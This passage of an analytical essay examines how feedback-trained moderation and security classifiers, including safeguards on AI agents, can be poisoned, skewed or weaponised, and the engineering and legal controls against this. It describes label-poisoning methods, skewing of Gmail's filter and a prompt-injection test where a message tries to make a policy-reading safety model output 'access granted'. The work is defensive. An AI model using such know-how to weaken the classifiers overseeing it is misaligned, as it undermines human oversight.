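Some of these people have far more influence than others. If 40 reviewers divide the running example's queue of 8,000 posts equally, each of them writes 200 labels, or 2.5% of all reviewer labels. A spammer's appeal adds a false label only if a reviewer wrongly grants it. In the example, reviewers wrongly granted 9 of the 285 appeals against correct removals, so a spammer who filed 1,000 more such appeals could expect to gain about 32 false "not violating" labels. Writing 1,000 appeals by hand would take a lot of work for so few labels, but software could do most of that work.

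Retraining on logged attacks carries a similar risk. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rapid Poison* that rapid-response retraining of AI safety classifiers is vulnerable to poisoning.

### Leniency and weaponised feedback

Bursztein uses "model skewing" for attackers shifting the line between good and bad content in their favour, and "feedback weaponization" for attackers using feedback to get good content treated as abusive. Skewing might lower a spam message's score from 0.93 to 0.55, so the fixed rule leaves it up. Weaponised feedback might raise the scores of a trader's listings from 0.55 to 0.92, so the same rule removes them.

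Wrongful removals are harder to detect than extra spam. Spam reaches many people, some of whom will report it, while wrongful removals affect a few people, who have to notice, appeal and win. In the running example, only a fifth of the people whose posts were wrongly removed appealed, so a platform that watched only its totals could easily miss a campaign against one trader.

Bursztein lists three motives for weaponising feedback: hurting competitors, revenge, and covering one's tracks. He shows a black-market post about using Google to take out a competitor, and describes 4chan users who left thousands of one-star ratings in 2017 to push down CNN's app in the app stores. Attackers have also inflated the popularity of other people's content, sometimes to get the owner punished. He therefore warns platforms not to assume that the owner of a photo with hundreds of fake likes paid for them.

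People can also make a classifier lenient without meaning any harm. If users approved an agent's permission requests without reading them, and the company trained the agent's safeguard on those approvals, the labels would be much the same as if the users had set out to weaken the safeguard.

### The attempts on Gmail

Some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly try to skew Gmail's filter by reporting large amounts of spam as legitimate. Bursztein reports at least four large-scale attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

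Since spam filters learn mostly from delivered messages, anyone who controls many mailboxes can send spam to them and report it as "not spam." Gmail's designers can't ignore these reports, because honest users need them to recover good messages from the spam folder.

Bursztein reports how many attempts there were, but not how far any of them moved the filter. The repetition suggests that the attempts sometimes worked or that they took very few resources. Gmail also combines several classifiers with a reputation system, so skewing one component would not necessarily change what happens to a message.

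### Antivirus companies that copied one another

When a company trains on another company's labels, the company supplying the labels can write to the training set, and so can anyone who can fool that supplier. Antivirus vendors learned this through VirusTotal, a service that runs uploaded files through many vendors' scanners and shares the results with the industry.

Kalkuhl (2010), an analyst at Kaspersky Lab, describes a test in which a German computer magazine created a clean file, asked Kaspersky to add a false detection for it, and uploaded it to VirusTotal. Some months later, more than 20 scanners detected the file. Kaspersky then ran a larger demonstration, described in ESET's *Kaspersky, Virus Total and Unacceptable Shortcuts* (2010). The company made 20 harmless programs, added false detections for ten of them, and uploaded them all. Ten days later, up to 14 other vendors were detecting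 files from the falsely labelled group.

ESET, a rival whose own product had not flagged the files, thought the demonstration was weaker evidence than it seemed. Several vendors had flagged only one or two files, and one had called them "suspicious" only in its online scanner. Vendors may also have copied a detection temporarily and dropped it after a proper analysis. But ESET agreed that vendors need to validate what they receive, and it raised the possibility that the error had spread to files nobody had mislabelled. At least two products reportedly went on to flag a trivial new program built with the same compiler and settings, perhaps because the false detections had led them to treat that compiler's output as suspicious.

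Kaspersky's Russian competitor Dr.Web ran a similar test without false labels. Its chief executive told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that the company sent slightly modified clean files to a testing laboratory and said they were clean. Seven products flagged the files at once, and half of the products did a week later. Panda Security's *Automated False Positives* says that no vendor, including Kaspersky, is immune to the problem.

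In August 2015, Reuters reported a much more serious allegation from two anonymous former employees, who said that Kaspersky had secretly tricked rivals into flagging good files, on and off for more than ten years. They said its engineers had put bad code into copies of common software and sent the copies anonymously to VirusTotal, so that rivals' products would also flag the originals. Kaspersky Lab (2015) called the accusations "meritless and simply false" and said that it had been among the victims of such an attack in 2012. When Reuters later obtained emails on the subject, Kaspersky Lab (2015) said in a second statement that the emails "may not be legitimate". Dr.Web's chief executive also questioned the timing of the accusations, given the tension between Russia and the United States.

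The public evidence doesn't settle the dispute over who was responsible, but there is much stronger evidence that somebody carried out such attacks. In March 2013, Microsoft's antivirus program quarantined legitimate printer code because somebody had circulated a doctored copy. Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky to that incident. Microsoft's researchers later found thousands of good files that someone had altered to look malicious. AVG, another antivirus vendor, described receiving waves of bad samples about four times a year for some four years, until it set up special filters and improved its detection engine.

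Copying also makes agreement between vendors less informative. Suppose each of four vendors wrongly flags 1% of clean files. If their mistakes are independent, all four will flag the same clean file once in 100 million cases, but if three of them copy the fourth, this will happen once in 100. The four-product rule Haque and colleagues used to label malware is therefore sound only if the products reach their verdicts independently. The rule was probably safer by the time of their study than in 2010, since by 2015 security executives were telling Reuters that vendors had become less willing to accept a competitor's verdict.

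### When 1% of users coordinate

*With a Little Help From My Friends* (De Toni, Consonni and colleagues, 2026) simulated a coordinated group on a video platform, using data from the Chinese service Kuaishou, where viewers can mark a video as "Not Interested". The system it tested predicts how likely a viewer is to mark each video this way and filters out videos above a risk threshold. It sets the threshold from viewers' past feedback to keep the share of unwanted recommendations below a chosen level α. Feedback therefore moves the threshold while the model stays fixed, which is the reverse of the usual arrangement in enforcement.

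Suppose the system calibrates its threshold on *Q* users, of whom *K* coordinate and flag an average share *r* of their recommendations. De Toni and colleagues prove that for everyone else

expected share unwanted ≤ max{0, α − (*K*/(*Q* + 1)) × *r*}.

If 40 of 3,999 users coordinate to flag everything they see and α is 1.5%, they take up 1 percentage point of the allowance, so the system has to hold everyone else to 0.5%. It does this by filtering far more videos and filling the gaps with ones that people have already watched. In the worst case, 80% of recommendations were repeats.

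A coordinated group of 1% of users cut ranking quality for the others by up to 20%, measured by nDCG, which gives a ranking more credit for placing relevant items near the top. The 20% is a worst case in which the group knows the system's internal risk scores and flags the videos with the lowest scores. Flagging videos with many likes, which anyone can do, was much less effective. When 0.2% of users each flagged a tenth of what they saw, nDCG fell by about 10% in the worst case and by about 2% when they chose popular videos.

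The group had so much influence because honest users rarely pressed the "Not Interested" button. The average Kuaishou user marks about 0.002% of videos this way. De Toni and colleagues point out that a few people who press the button often in good faith, perhaps because they are tired of repeats, could have a similar effect.

The group could not suppress a category of its choice. Flagging every video with a particular tag reduced that category's exposure no more than flagging the same number of videos at random. The threshold depends on how many recommendations people flag, not which ones.

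The simulation never retrained the model, so this result is less reassuring for enforcement than it seems. A retrained classifier learns which items people flagged. De Toni and colleagues cite an earlier study of music recommendation in which fans who controlled as little as 0.01% of the training data made an underrepresented artist significantly more visible by reordering their playlists. If a platform trained directly on reports, a group could probably suppress a topic similarly.

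Calibrating a separate threshold on each user's own feedback removed most of the damage. This works for a personal feed, where a false report then affects only the person who made it, but it would not work for removals, because a removed post disappears for everyone.

### How far a bounded share can drag a detector

If a detector is simple enough, one can calculate how far an attacker can move it. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) studies a detector that represents each web request as a point, keeps the average of recent normal requests as its centre, and flags anything farther than a distance *r* from that centre. Each accepted request updates the centre. An attacker who wants to get a malicious request through sends requests just inside the boundary, on the side nearest the malicious one. The detector accepts them, and each one moves the centre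 a little towards the malicious request.

Let *D* be how far the centre has moved, measured in units of *r*. If the detector averages the latest *n* points and the attacker supplies all the new ones, then after *i* of them

*D* = *i*/*n*.

With *n* at 1,000, moving the centre by three radii takes 3,000 points. If the detector instead keeps every past point, *D* is at most ln(1 + *i*/*n*), and the same shift takes about 19,000 points. But keeping every point also makes the detector slow to adapt to legitimate changes in traffic.

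The attacker does much worse when most of the traffic is honest. Suppose a share ν of the new points comes from the attacker. Each of those moves the centre forward by 1/*n* of a radius, and each honest point pulls it back by *D*/*n* on average. The two forces balance when ν = (1 − ν) × *D*, so however long the attack goes on,

expected *D* ≤ ν/(1 − ν).

An attacker with 5% of the traffic can move the centre by about 0.05 radii, and one with 15% can move it by about 0.18. Attacking for longer doesn't raise this limit, because it depends only on the attacker's share of the traffic.

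The result holds even if the attacker knows the algorithm and all its data, but it relies on other assumptions. The attacker can add points but can't alter existing ones. Honest traffic keeps the same average throughout, and the detector accepts all of it. Kloft and Laskov call this last assumption artificial, since a centre that has moved far enough will start to reject honest requests. They therefore analyse a second version that returns to a safe state and stops learning if more than a share α of honest requests is rejected. The limit becomes

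expected *D* ≤ (ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α)).

With ν at 10% and α at 0.5%, this gives 0.117 instead of 0.111, so the more realistic version costs the defender little.

Kloft and Laskov then measured how far real attacks lay outside the boundary, using 2,950 ordinary web requests and 20 kinds of exploit. The nearest lay 0.058 radii beyond it and the farthest 0.179, so an attacker would need between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic. For one exploit with a predicted minimum of 15.2%, a simulated attack failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%. The test was small and the detector far simpler than a moderation classifier, so those percentages don't carry over. A defender of a moderation classifier should probably still limit the attacker's share of the data, because limiting the number of attempts only delays the attack's success.

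### A guarantee from counting votes

A modern classifier has no single centre for an attacker to move, but engineers can train one so that its resistance to poisoning can be worked out by counting votes. They divide the accounts that supply labels into *k* groups, using a fixed formula on each account's identifier, and train a separate classifier on each group's labels, so each account can influence only one of them. The platform removes a post if most of the classifiers vote to remove it.

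Each account's labels reach only one classifier, so an attacker with *a* accounts can corrupt at most *a* classifiers. Changing one vote reduces the winning side's lead by two. If the lead on a post is *g* votes, the attacker can't change the decision as long as

2*a* < *g*.

Suppose 80 of 101 classifiers vote to allow a post and 21 vote to remove it. The lead is 59, so an attacker with 29 or fewer accounts can't get the post removed, but one with 30 might. This is a certified bound, meaning that it holds whatever labels the attacker's accounts supply.

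The guarantee holds only if the attacker's accounts don't influence anyone else's labels, for example by flooding the queue and so changing what other people review. It also requires that anything the classifiers share, such as a starting model, has not been poisoned. It covers only whether the decision changes, so if honest labels would have led the platform to remove a permitted post, the guarantee applies equally to that mistaken removal.

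The main drawback is lower accuracy, because each classifier learns from only a fraction of the labels. If 10,000 labels are split among 101 classifiers, each gets about 99. With 11 groups, each classifier would get about 900, but even a unanimous vote would protect against only five accounts. A platform might reasonably use this design for labels from the public and train an ordinary classifier on labels from its own reviewers.

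### What a cap buys

Both kinds of limit depend on how much of the training data an attacker controls. Bursztein recommends preventing a small group of users or internet addresses from supplying a large part of it, for example by capping how many examples each user can contribute.

Suppose the training set has 10,000 labels and each account may supply 5. To control 1% of the set, an attacker needs 100 labels and therefore 20 accounts. In general, with *N* labels, a cap of *c* per account, and a price *p* for each account, a share ν costs

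(ν × *N* ÷ *c*) × *p*.

The cap stops one angry person with one account, but 20 accounts may cost very little. De Toni and colleagues cite research that found hiring 100 real users to interact with a chosen profile costs $0.80 to $3.00. At those rates, 20 users would cost 16 to 60 cents. Having each user supply five labels would presumably cost more, but hardly enough to deter a business that wants a competitor's listings removed.

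If the platform accepts labels only from accounts that are at least six months old and have a verified phone number, and such accounts sell for $5, the same 1% costs $100. Lowering the cap to one label per account would also raise the cost fivefold, but it would discard most of the labels from honest people who report often. Requiring older, verified accounts seems the better choice, although it excludes labels from new users, who may be the ones a harasser targets. Bursztein adds that limits on accounts and addresses have helped create a busy black market in both.

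A cap on the number of labels per account has to apply to the whole training set. If each account may supply 5 labels a day and the set covers 90 days, one account can supply 450 labels, or 4.5% of a 10,000-label set.

Even a well-enforced limit of 1% overall may leave small topics exposed. Suppose the attacker's 100 labels all concern refurbished phones, and honest users supplied only 50 labels on that topic. The attacker then supplied two-thirds of the labels the classifier learns from on that topic. A platform therefore needs to check who supplied the labels on each topic as well as in total, particularly where honest users rarely report anything.

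Decaying weights, which Bursztein also suggests, are a gentler version of a cap. The first label from an account might count fully, and each later one 0.8 times as much as the one before. However many labels the account supplies, their total weight stays below

1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … = 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5.

This limits an account about as tightly as a cap of 5 but still gives the sixth report some weight. However, an attacker gains more from spreading labels across accounts than under the cap. The combined weight is about 67 for 20 accounts with five labels each, and 100 for 100 accounts with one label each.

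### Reputation, and reports that only nominate

A platform can also weight reporters by how often they have been right. If reporters make mistakes independently, the best weight for a reporter who is right with probability *p* is proportional to ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). A reporter who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.4, and one who guesses at random gets zero. New accounts can start near zero, which makes buying them less useful.

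Coordinated reporters don't make independent mistakes, and people can build up a reputation and then abuse it. An account that correctly reports 95 pieces of obvious spam and then makes five false reports about a rival has still been right 95% of the time. If reviewers check a random tenth of its reports, there is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that they check none of the false ones. Checking more of the reports that could seriously hurt someone would help, as would keeping a separate reputation for each topic. The checks must also be independent of the classifier, or reporters will earn their reputation by agreeing with it.

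In the antivirus demonstrations, vendors copied Kaspersky's false detections without checking them because Kaspersky was usually right. A reporter's good reputation justifies reviewing its reports sooner, but it is a weak reason to accept them without review.

To counter weaponised feedback, Bursztein advises platforms to assess whether feedback is authentic and combine it with other signals before it leads to a penalty. If 200 reports remove a post automatically, anyone with 200 accounts can remove posts. If the reports only send the post to a reviewer, those accounts can trigger a review, but the reviewer decides whether to remove the post.

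The same separation has to hold in training. A platform that never punishes anyone based on reports alone might still train its classifier on those reports as "violating" labels. The reports would then lead to penalties a few weeks later, when the retrained classifier scored similar posts above 0.9. It's safer to use reports to select items for review and to use only the reviewers' verdicts as labels.

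Attackers can still influence which items reviewers see. If they added 4,000 false reports to the queue of 8,000, reviewers already at capacity would leave a third of the 12,000 items unread. A group could also report real violations only when they come from a community it dislikes. The classifier might then learn to treat that community's vocabulary as a sign of abuse, even though every label was correct. A random sample that nobody outside the platform can influence would help correct this.

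### Article 23 of the Digital Services Act

Article 23 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to act against some of this abuse. If a person or organisation frequently submits manifestly unfounded notices or complaints, the platform must warn them and then stop processing their submissions for a reasonable period. It must judge each case individually, considering the number of unfounded submissions, their share of the submitter's total, the seriousness of the misuse and, where possible, the submitter's intent. It must also explain its policy in its terms and conditions.

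Considering the share of notices that are unfounded protects people who report a great deal. Someone who sends 1,000 notices, 20 of them unfounded, is probably a valuable reporter, while someone who sends only 20, all unfounded, probably isn't. The word "manifestly" protects people who make honest mistakes. This caution is sensible because a suspended user may also lose the platform's ordinary way of contesting a wrongful removal.

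The article covers persistent individuals much better than coordinated groups. If 500 people each send one false notice about the same trader, none of them has sent false notices frequently. The Act addresses such campaigns in Article 34, which, as De Toni and colleagues note, requires very large platforms to consider coordinated manipulation when they assess the risks of their services.

Article 23 also doesn't cover training data. When a platform suspends an abusive reporter, it stops processing that reporter's new notices, but any labels from the old notices stay in the training set. Engineers can remove those labels only if they know which account each one came from, and they then have to retrain the classifier without them.

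## What keeps a retrained classifier within bounds?

The first control, recording where each label came from, has to be in place before training starts. Suppose the hypothetical platform is about to replace version 11 of its classifier with version 12. Its engineers save a frozen copy of the training data, including each label's origin and the policy version it followed.

The engineers can then compare the new dataset with the last one. By counting labels, they might find that the share of violations has risen from 20% to 25%, which would push up every score, or that 20 accounts supplied most of the labels on refurbished phones. If version 12 later performs badly, they can remove a suspect group of labels and train again. They can't use the frozen copy to find violations that nobody labelled. Training on it again may also produce a different classifier. Hatherley notes that even changing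 the order of the training data can produce a substantially different model, so the platform has to store the trained model too.

### The golden set

A golden set is a curated set of items with trusted labels that a new classifier must classify correctly before release. Bursztein recommends using a mix of known attacks and normal content that represents what the system receives, so that the platform can detect a poisoning attack before it harms users. If the set includes 50 permitted listings for refurbished phones and version 12 scores 30 of them above 0.9, the platform can stop the release before any trader loses a listing.

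The test set catches only failures that somebody thought to include. If engineers build it from past enforcement, an earlier classifier will have scored nearly every item at 0.6 or more. Harassing slang that scores 0.3 will be missing, so a retrained classifier that misses all such slang can still get a perfect score. Adding items from an exploration sample helps, though few of them will be violations.

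A golden set is also too small to measure rare mistakes. Version 11 wrongly removes about 0.03% of permitted posts. If version 12 wrongly removed four times as many, it would average just over one mistake on 1,000 permitted posts in the golden set, and would have about a 30% chance of making none.

Reusing a golden set to choose between models weakens the test further. Suppose engineers train 20 candidate versions, each truly 95% accurate, and release the one that scores highest on a golden set of 1,000 items. If the candidates' errors are unrelated, the winner will score about 96.3% on average through luck. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), guidance from the US regulator of medical devices, distinguishes tuning data from test data. Developers use tuning data to compare candidate models, which counts as part of training, and estimate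 performance on test data that the model has never seen. Under that distinction, a golden set that engineers use to pick the winner is tuning data.

The golden set can also leak into training more directly. Engineers who look at the classifier's failures on the set may add similar examples to the training data until the new version passes, or a spammer may repost a message from the set and enforcement may add the copy to the training data. A platform can limit this by searching the training data for near-copies, keeping part of the set hidden from engineers until the final test, and regularly replacing some of the items. It also has to relabel the set when the policy changes.

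### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, a new classifier scores live traffic while the old one keeps making the decisions. Bursztein calls this a dark launch and also suggests backtesting, or running the new classifier on past traffic.

| Version 11 | Version 12 | Posts | Permitted posts among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes | Would remove | 5,600 | 100 |
| Removes | Would not remove | 400 | 200 |
| Does not remove | Would remove | 1,300 | 300 |

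To compare the quality of the two versions' removals, reviewers need to label only the 1,700 posts on which the versions disagree, because the 5,600 posts that both remove count equally for each. Reviewers should not see either version's score. Version 12 would remove 800 more violating posts than the other version (1,000 gained and 200 lost) and 100 more permitted posts (300 new mistakes and 200 corrected).

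If the platform labels only the posts on which the two versions disagree, it will miss the mistakes they share, such as the 100 permitted posts in the first row and the slang posts that both versions allow. It needs random samples to find those. Shadow mode also doesn't show how people will react, because spammers don't change their wording in response to a classifier that isn't blocking anything.

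Classifier versions are also harder to compare on AI agents' actions, because blocking one action can change the ones that follow. If version 11 allowed an agent's third action but version 12 would have blocked it, a team can compare the two versions fairly only up to that action. To learn what the agent would have done after the block, the team has to rerun the task with version 12 in an isolated copy of the system.

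The same run also measures churn. The 1,700 posts equal 28% of version 11's removals. If the platform's limit is 10%, it holds this release until somebody can explain the change. The limit catches poisoning, a shift in the training mix or a software bug if the effect is large, but it misses a change that removes one trader's 40 listings and little else.

A strict limit would also block overdue corrections, since a version that recognises the slang should change many decisions. The limit works better as a trigger for investigation than as a ban. Small changes also add up, so twelve monthly releases that each change 5% of removals could together change as many as 60%. Comparing each candidate with a fixed reference version, as well as with the version now in service, would reveal this cumulative change.

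### Thresholds, staged release and rollback

At a threshold of 0.9, version 12 would remove 6,900 posts, 400 of them wrongly, for a precision of 94.2%. If the platform chose 0.9 to get 95%, it needs to recalibrate. Raising the threshold to 0.91 might send 150 of those posts to reviewers instead, half of them permitted, and bring precision back to 95.2%. Engineers could get the same result by rescaling the scores, but the change would be easier to find if they edited the threshold, because the edit would appear in the rule's history.

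Recalibrating on contaminated labels could lead engineers to lower the threshold when they should raise it. A single threshold also can't be right for every kind of post if version 12 overestimates the risk of traders' listings and underestimates the risk of slang.

The platform next gives version 12 control over 1% of accounts, then 10%, then all of them. This staged release can reveal problems that shadow mode can't, including a surge in appeals, a sudden doubling of the review queue, or a drop in reviewers' performance. Hatherley cites research in which people who had learned when to trust a model did markedly worse for a while after an update changed its behaviour.

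The early stages of a rollout catch only large failures. At 1% of traffic, version 12 would wrongly remove about four posts, compared with three for version 11, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Appeals also take time to arrive, so a stage that lasts one day will mostly test whether the software crashes.

While both versions are running, identical posts can get different decisions. Hatherley describes a similar problem when two hospitals each update their own copy of a diagnostic system. A doctor can enter the same details at both and get different diagnoses. A spammer with accounts in both groups could compare the results and learn what version 12 blocks before the platform fully deploys it.

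If version 12 goes wrong, engineers roll back to version 11, along with its thresholds and preparation software. Version 11 then classifies new posts, but posts that version 12 removed stay down unless somebody rechecks them. Nobody can recall an email that an agent has already sent. If the platform exported a month of version 12's removals to the training data as violations, version 13 could learn the same mistakes. Engineers can find those labels only if each one records the classifier version that produced it. Bursztein adds that a team should have controls ready to delay or halt processing while it debugs a classifier, and should know in advance whom to call.

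### What must the log hold?

To reproduce the decision on a post that version 12 removed, an auditor needs the score, the version of the rule with its thresholds, and any other facts the rule used, such as the account's age. If the platform lets some items through at random, as Stripe did, the log must also record the result of the random draw. The log must store the exact score, because rounding 0.8996 to 0.90 can make a correct decision look like an error.

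With these records, a reviewer can reproduce the step from score to decision. Checking the score itself also requires the post as it was when scored, the stored model and the software that prepared the text. Even then, the recomputed score may differ slightly because some systems give varying scores to identical input, so the original score still needs to be logged. A digital fingerprint of the post can prove that two copies match, but the post can't be rescored from it. If another company runs the classifier and has retired the old version, the logged score may be the only evidence left.

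Logs don't eliminate update opacity, but an auditor with the stored models from before and after an update can at least establish that the classifier caused a change and that nobody had edited the rule.

### Rules that ignore the score

The checks above try to keep scores from moving too far. A rule engine can also guarantee that some decisions don't depend on the score at all. Let *s* be the score and *z* the facts that software records directly, such as which tool an agent wants to call and whether a person has approved it. The decision is *R*(*s*, *z*), and it is independent of the score for a given *z* if

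*R*(*s*, *z*) is the same for every *s* from 0 to 1.

Engineers can test this without the classifier. If the only cutoffs are 0.6 and 0.9, they need to try just one score from each of the three bands.

An outright ban on a tool passes the test, as long as no score-based rule can override it. So does requiring a person to approve every transfer above $10,000. On a platform, an equivalent rule might limit how many messages a new account can send, or allow only a person to close an account. A platform can't write a score-independent rule against hate speech in general, because it relies on the classifier to recognise hate speech.

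Rules that always allow some tool calls and always block others limit how much retraining can change. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 tool calls a day. The rules always allow 6,000 harmless ones, such as calls to a calculator, always block 200, and leave the other 3,800 to the classifier. Even a bad retraining can then change at most 38% of the decisions. However, the classifier can't stop an attack that uses an always-allowed call, and the bans will block some legitimate work.

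Banning a specific tool doesn't block other ways of doing the same thing. Forbidding a file-deletion tool, for example, achieves little if the agent can also delete files with shell commands. And if a model decides which files are confidential, as in VEPA, retraining that model can change which files the agent is banned from sending.

### Classifiers that read a written policy

Another approach tries to avoid retraining by giving a language model the written policy together with the item to classify. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that work this way and that anyone can download. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a conventional classifier isn't given the policy and learns it indirectly from labelled examples. The new models take the policy as input each time and return a conclusion with their reasoning, so a developer can change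 the policy without retraining the model.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares the two safeguard models with other OpenAI models. In the first test, a model received several policies at once and scored a point only if its answers matched the golden set on every policy. The other two tests used existing collections of moderation data and chatbot queries.

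| Model | All policies correct | F1, moderation data | F1, chatbot queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

The first column understates how accurate the models are on a single policy. If there were ten policies and errors on them were independent, a model that got 92.6% right on each would get all ten right only 46% of the time. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, so accuracy on a single policy remains unknown. It acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still perform better, and that the new models take too much time and computing power to check everything on a large platform. OpenAI tested its own models, and the results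 date from 2025, so newer models may do better.

A model that classifies posts by reading a policy also reads the posts themselves, so a spammer could try to change its decision by hiding an instruction in a post, without poisoning any training data. OpenAI ran a related test on two of these models in a chat setting, a use it doesn't recommend for them. A user's message tried to make the model write "access granted" when its instructions forbade that. The larger model passed 73% of these tests and the smaller one 51%, both below the models they were built from. The tests don't measure how often a hidden instruction would change a classification, but the results are a good reason to test for that before relying on such a model.

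The written reasoning is also a weaker safeguard than it seems. OpenAI warns that it can include invented content that doesn't match the policy the model was given. A platform that used this reasoning to explain a removal to an author might cite a rule that doesn't exist.

### Does the loop end?

Enforcement still feeds back into a system like this, mostly through the policy text. OpenAI's diagram of the design includes a loop labelled "policy iteration", and the company says it often launches new products under strict policies and adjusts them as it learns about the risks. For example, if 40 traders win appeals and a policy writer adds a sentence permitting refurbished goods, decisions on listings change that day. People whose harmless slang the system removes still rarely appeal, so policy writers don't add a sentence permitting it.

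The selection problem also remains. For topics such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to decide which content its internal Safety Reasoner examines. If a small classifier misses something, the larger model won't examine it, however the policy is worded.

Developers can also put past decisions into the prompt as examples. These have the same biases as a training set drawn from enforcement, and each one may have more influence. One false label among 10,000 probably has little effect, but one among 20 examples is 5% of the evidence. Or developers can have software try 200 wordings of the prompt and keep the one whose results best match past labels. This is a form of training that changes the prompt's wording instead of the model's weights, so contaminated labels would bias it in the same way.

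The model itself isn't fixed for good either. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgements, so labels shaped how it reads a policy. If *M* is the model and *P* the policy text, the output for an item *x* at time *t* is

*M*ₜ(*P*ₜ, *x*).

A change to either one can change the decision, and a log has to record both versions.

Moving the loop into text is still an improvement, since people can read, debate and undo an edit. But a readable edit can have unexpected effects, and even VEPA's rule changes turned some correct decisions into wrong ones. Neither OpenAI document measures how many decisions change when somebody edits a policy. An edited policy therefore needs testing on a golden set and in a shadow run as much as a retrained classifier does.

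### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Under EU law, as set out in the European Commission's *Article 15*, developers of high-risk AI systems that continue to learn in use must "eliminate or reduce as far as possible" the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. They must also address any such loops with appropriate mitigation measures. A separate paragraph requires measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning.

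This duty clearly covers a classifier that trains on its own mistaken removals. It is less clear whether it covers violations that were never labeled, where the problem is missing input. The article sets no numerical limits or tests, and *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that it needs more detailed standards to complement it. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the duty into questions for developers, such as which inputs the system learns from after deployment and how they keep poor outputs out of future learning. A company that records the source of every label could answer both questions.

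Many enforcement classifiers fall outside the article because it applies only to high-risk systems. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank paper that drew on support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, describes two groups of high-risk systems. The first is products, or safety components of products, that need an outside safety assessment under other EU laws. The second is systems for listed uses in eight areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Content moderation and spam filtering are not on the list.

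Whether an AI agent's classifier falls under the AI Act's high-risk rules depends on the agent's job. A classifier that guards a hiring agent would be part of a high-risk system. A classifier might also count as a safety component in its own right. Under the amended definition given in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a component has a safety function if its purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property. That would probably include a classifier that stops an agent from opening the wrong valve at a waterworks, but probably not one that stops it from emailing a budget.

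The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments adopted in July 2026, also postponed these duties. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products. According to Osborne Clarke, the Commission may limit how Article 15 and other requirements apply to some products where existing product law gives at least equal protection.

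### Is a retrained classifier a new system?

A high-risk system needs a fresh assessment after a "substantial modification". That means a change which the original assessment did not foresee and which affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. The European Commission's *Article 43* makes an exception for systems that continue to learn: changes that the developer determined in advance, and documented, don't count. (The Commission notes that the Omnibus has amended this article and that its page does not yet show the new wording.)

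A classifier that engineers retrain every month may not count as one that "continues to learn". The European Commission's *Recital 128* describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which fits a system that updates itself better than one that people update in batches. On that reading, the specific duty on feedback loops would not apply to monthly retraining, although the loop works the same way. The exception for systems that learn would not apply either, so the developer would have to show that the change was foreseen in the original assessment or did not affect compliance.

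A customer who makes a substantial modification takes on the developer's legal duties, and CERRE treats it as unsettled whether such cases qualify. In one of its examples, a company periodically retrains a hiring tool on the last twelve months of applications, and the tool's performance for different groups shifts slightly. In another, the company lowers the cutoff for its shortlist through the vendor's own settings, which may change the risks although no code or training data has changed. CERRE also lists replaced guardrails, altered safety thresholds and revised system prompts among the changes that could matter, so using a model that reads a written policy would not avoid the question.

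### The FDA's change control plans

The US Food and Drug Administration has a much more detailed process for approving changes in advance. A manufacturer of medical software can submit a predetermined change control plan along with its device. Once the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without applying again each time. The current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), divides a plan into a description of the changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

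A plan for an agent's guardrail might permit monthly retraining on newly labelled tool calls but prohibit new categories of action and thresholds outside 0.85 to 0.95. The protocol would specify blind labelling, a sealed test set and pass marks, such as 95% precision overall and at least 90% for every customer group. It would also set out how the company releases a version and when it rolls one back. The assessment would cover risks such as contaminated labels.

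The pass marks are fixed before the results are known, so the company can't lower them to pass a version that falls short. The FDA treats a failure to meet them as a departure from the plan, which could require a new application. Selling a device that departs from its plan would generally break the law, and the agency may respond with a seizure or an injunction. The guidance is not binding, but the system of authorised plans is based on a statute.

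The FDA also has a rule against gradual drift. Many manufacturers win clearance by showing that a new device is substantially equivalent to an older one. If the older device has a change plan, manufacturers must compare the new device with the version that existed before any changes under the plan. Otherwise each new device could be slightly worse than the last and still pass. Al-Faruque (2024), in *Final FDA guidance on PCCP includes clarification on version control*, reports that the final guidance added a section on tracking versions.

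Approving changes in advance suits routine retraining better than emergencies. Attackers disguise their attacks to get past a guardrail, which a disease doesn't do to get past a diagnostic program, and nobody can describe next month's attack in advance. A plan could still authorise the method of responding, with fixed tests and a time limit for any emergency rule.

Even a plan that works as intended covers only one system. CERRE imagines a hospital where one program estimates patients' risk before surgery, and a second uses that estimate to set the sensitivity of its alarms on the ward afterwards. The first program's maker recalibrates it under an approved plan, and its estimates improve for elderly patients. The second program may now perform worse, because its maker tested it with the old estimates. A company that applies fixed rules to another company's scores faces the same risk, and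 the supplier's release tests won't include those rules.
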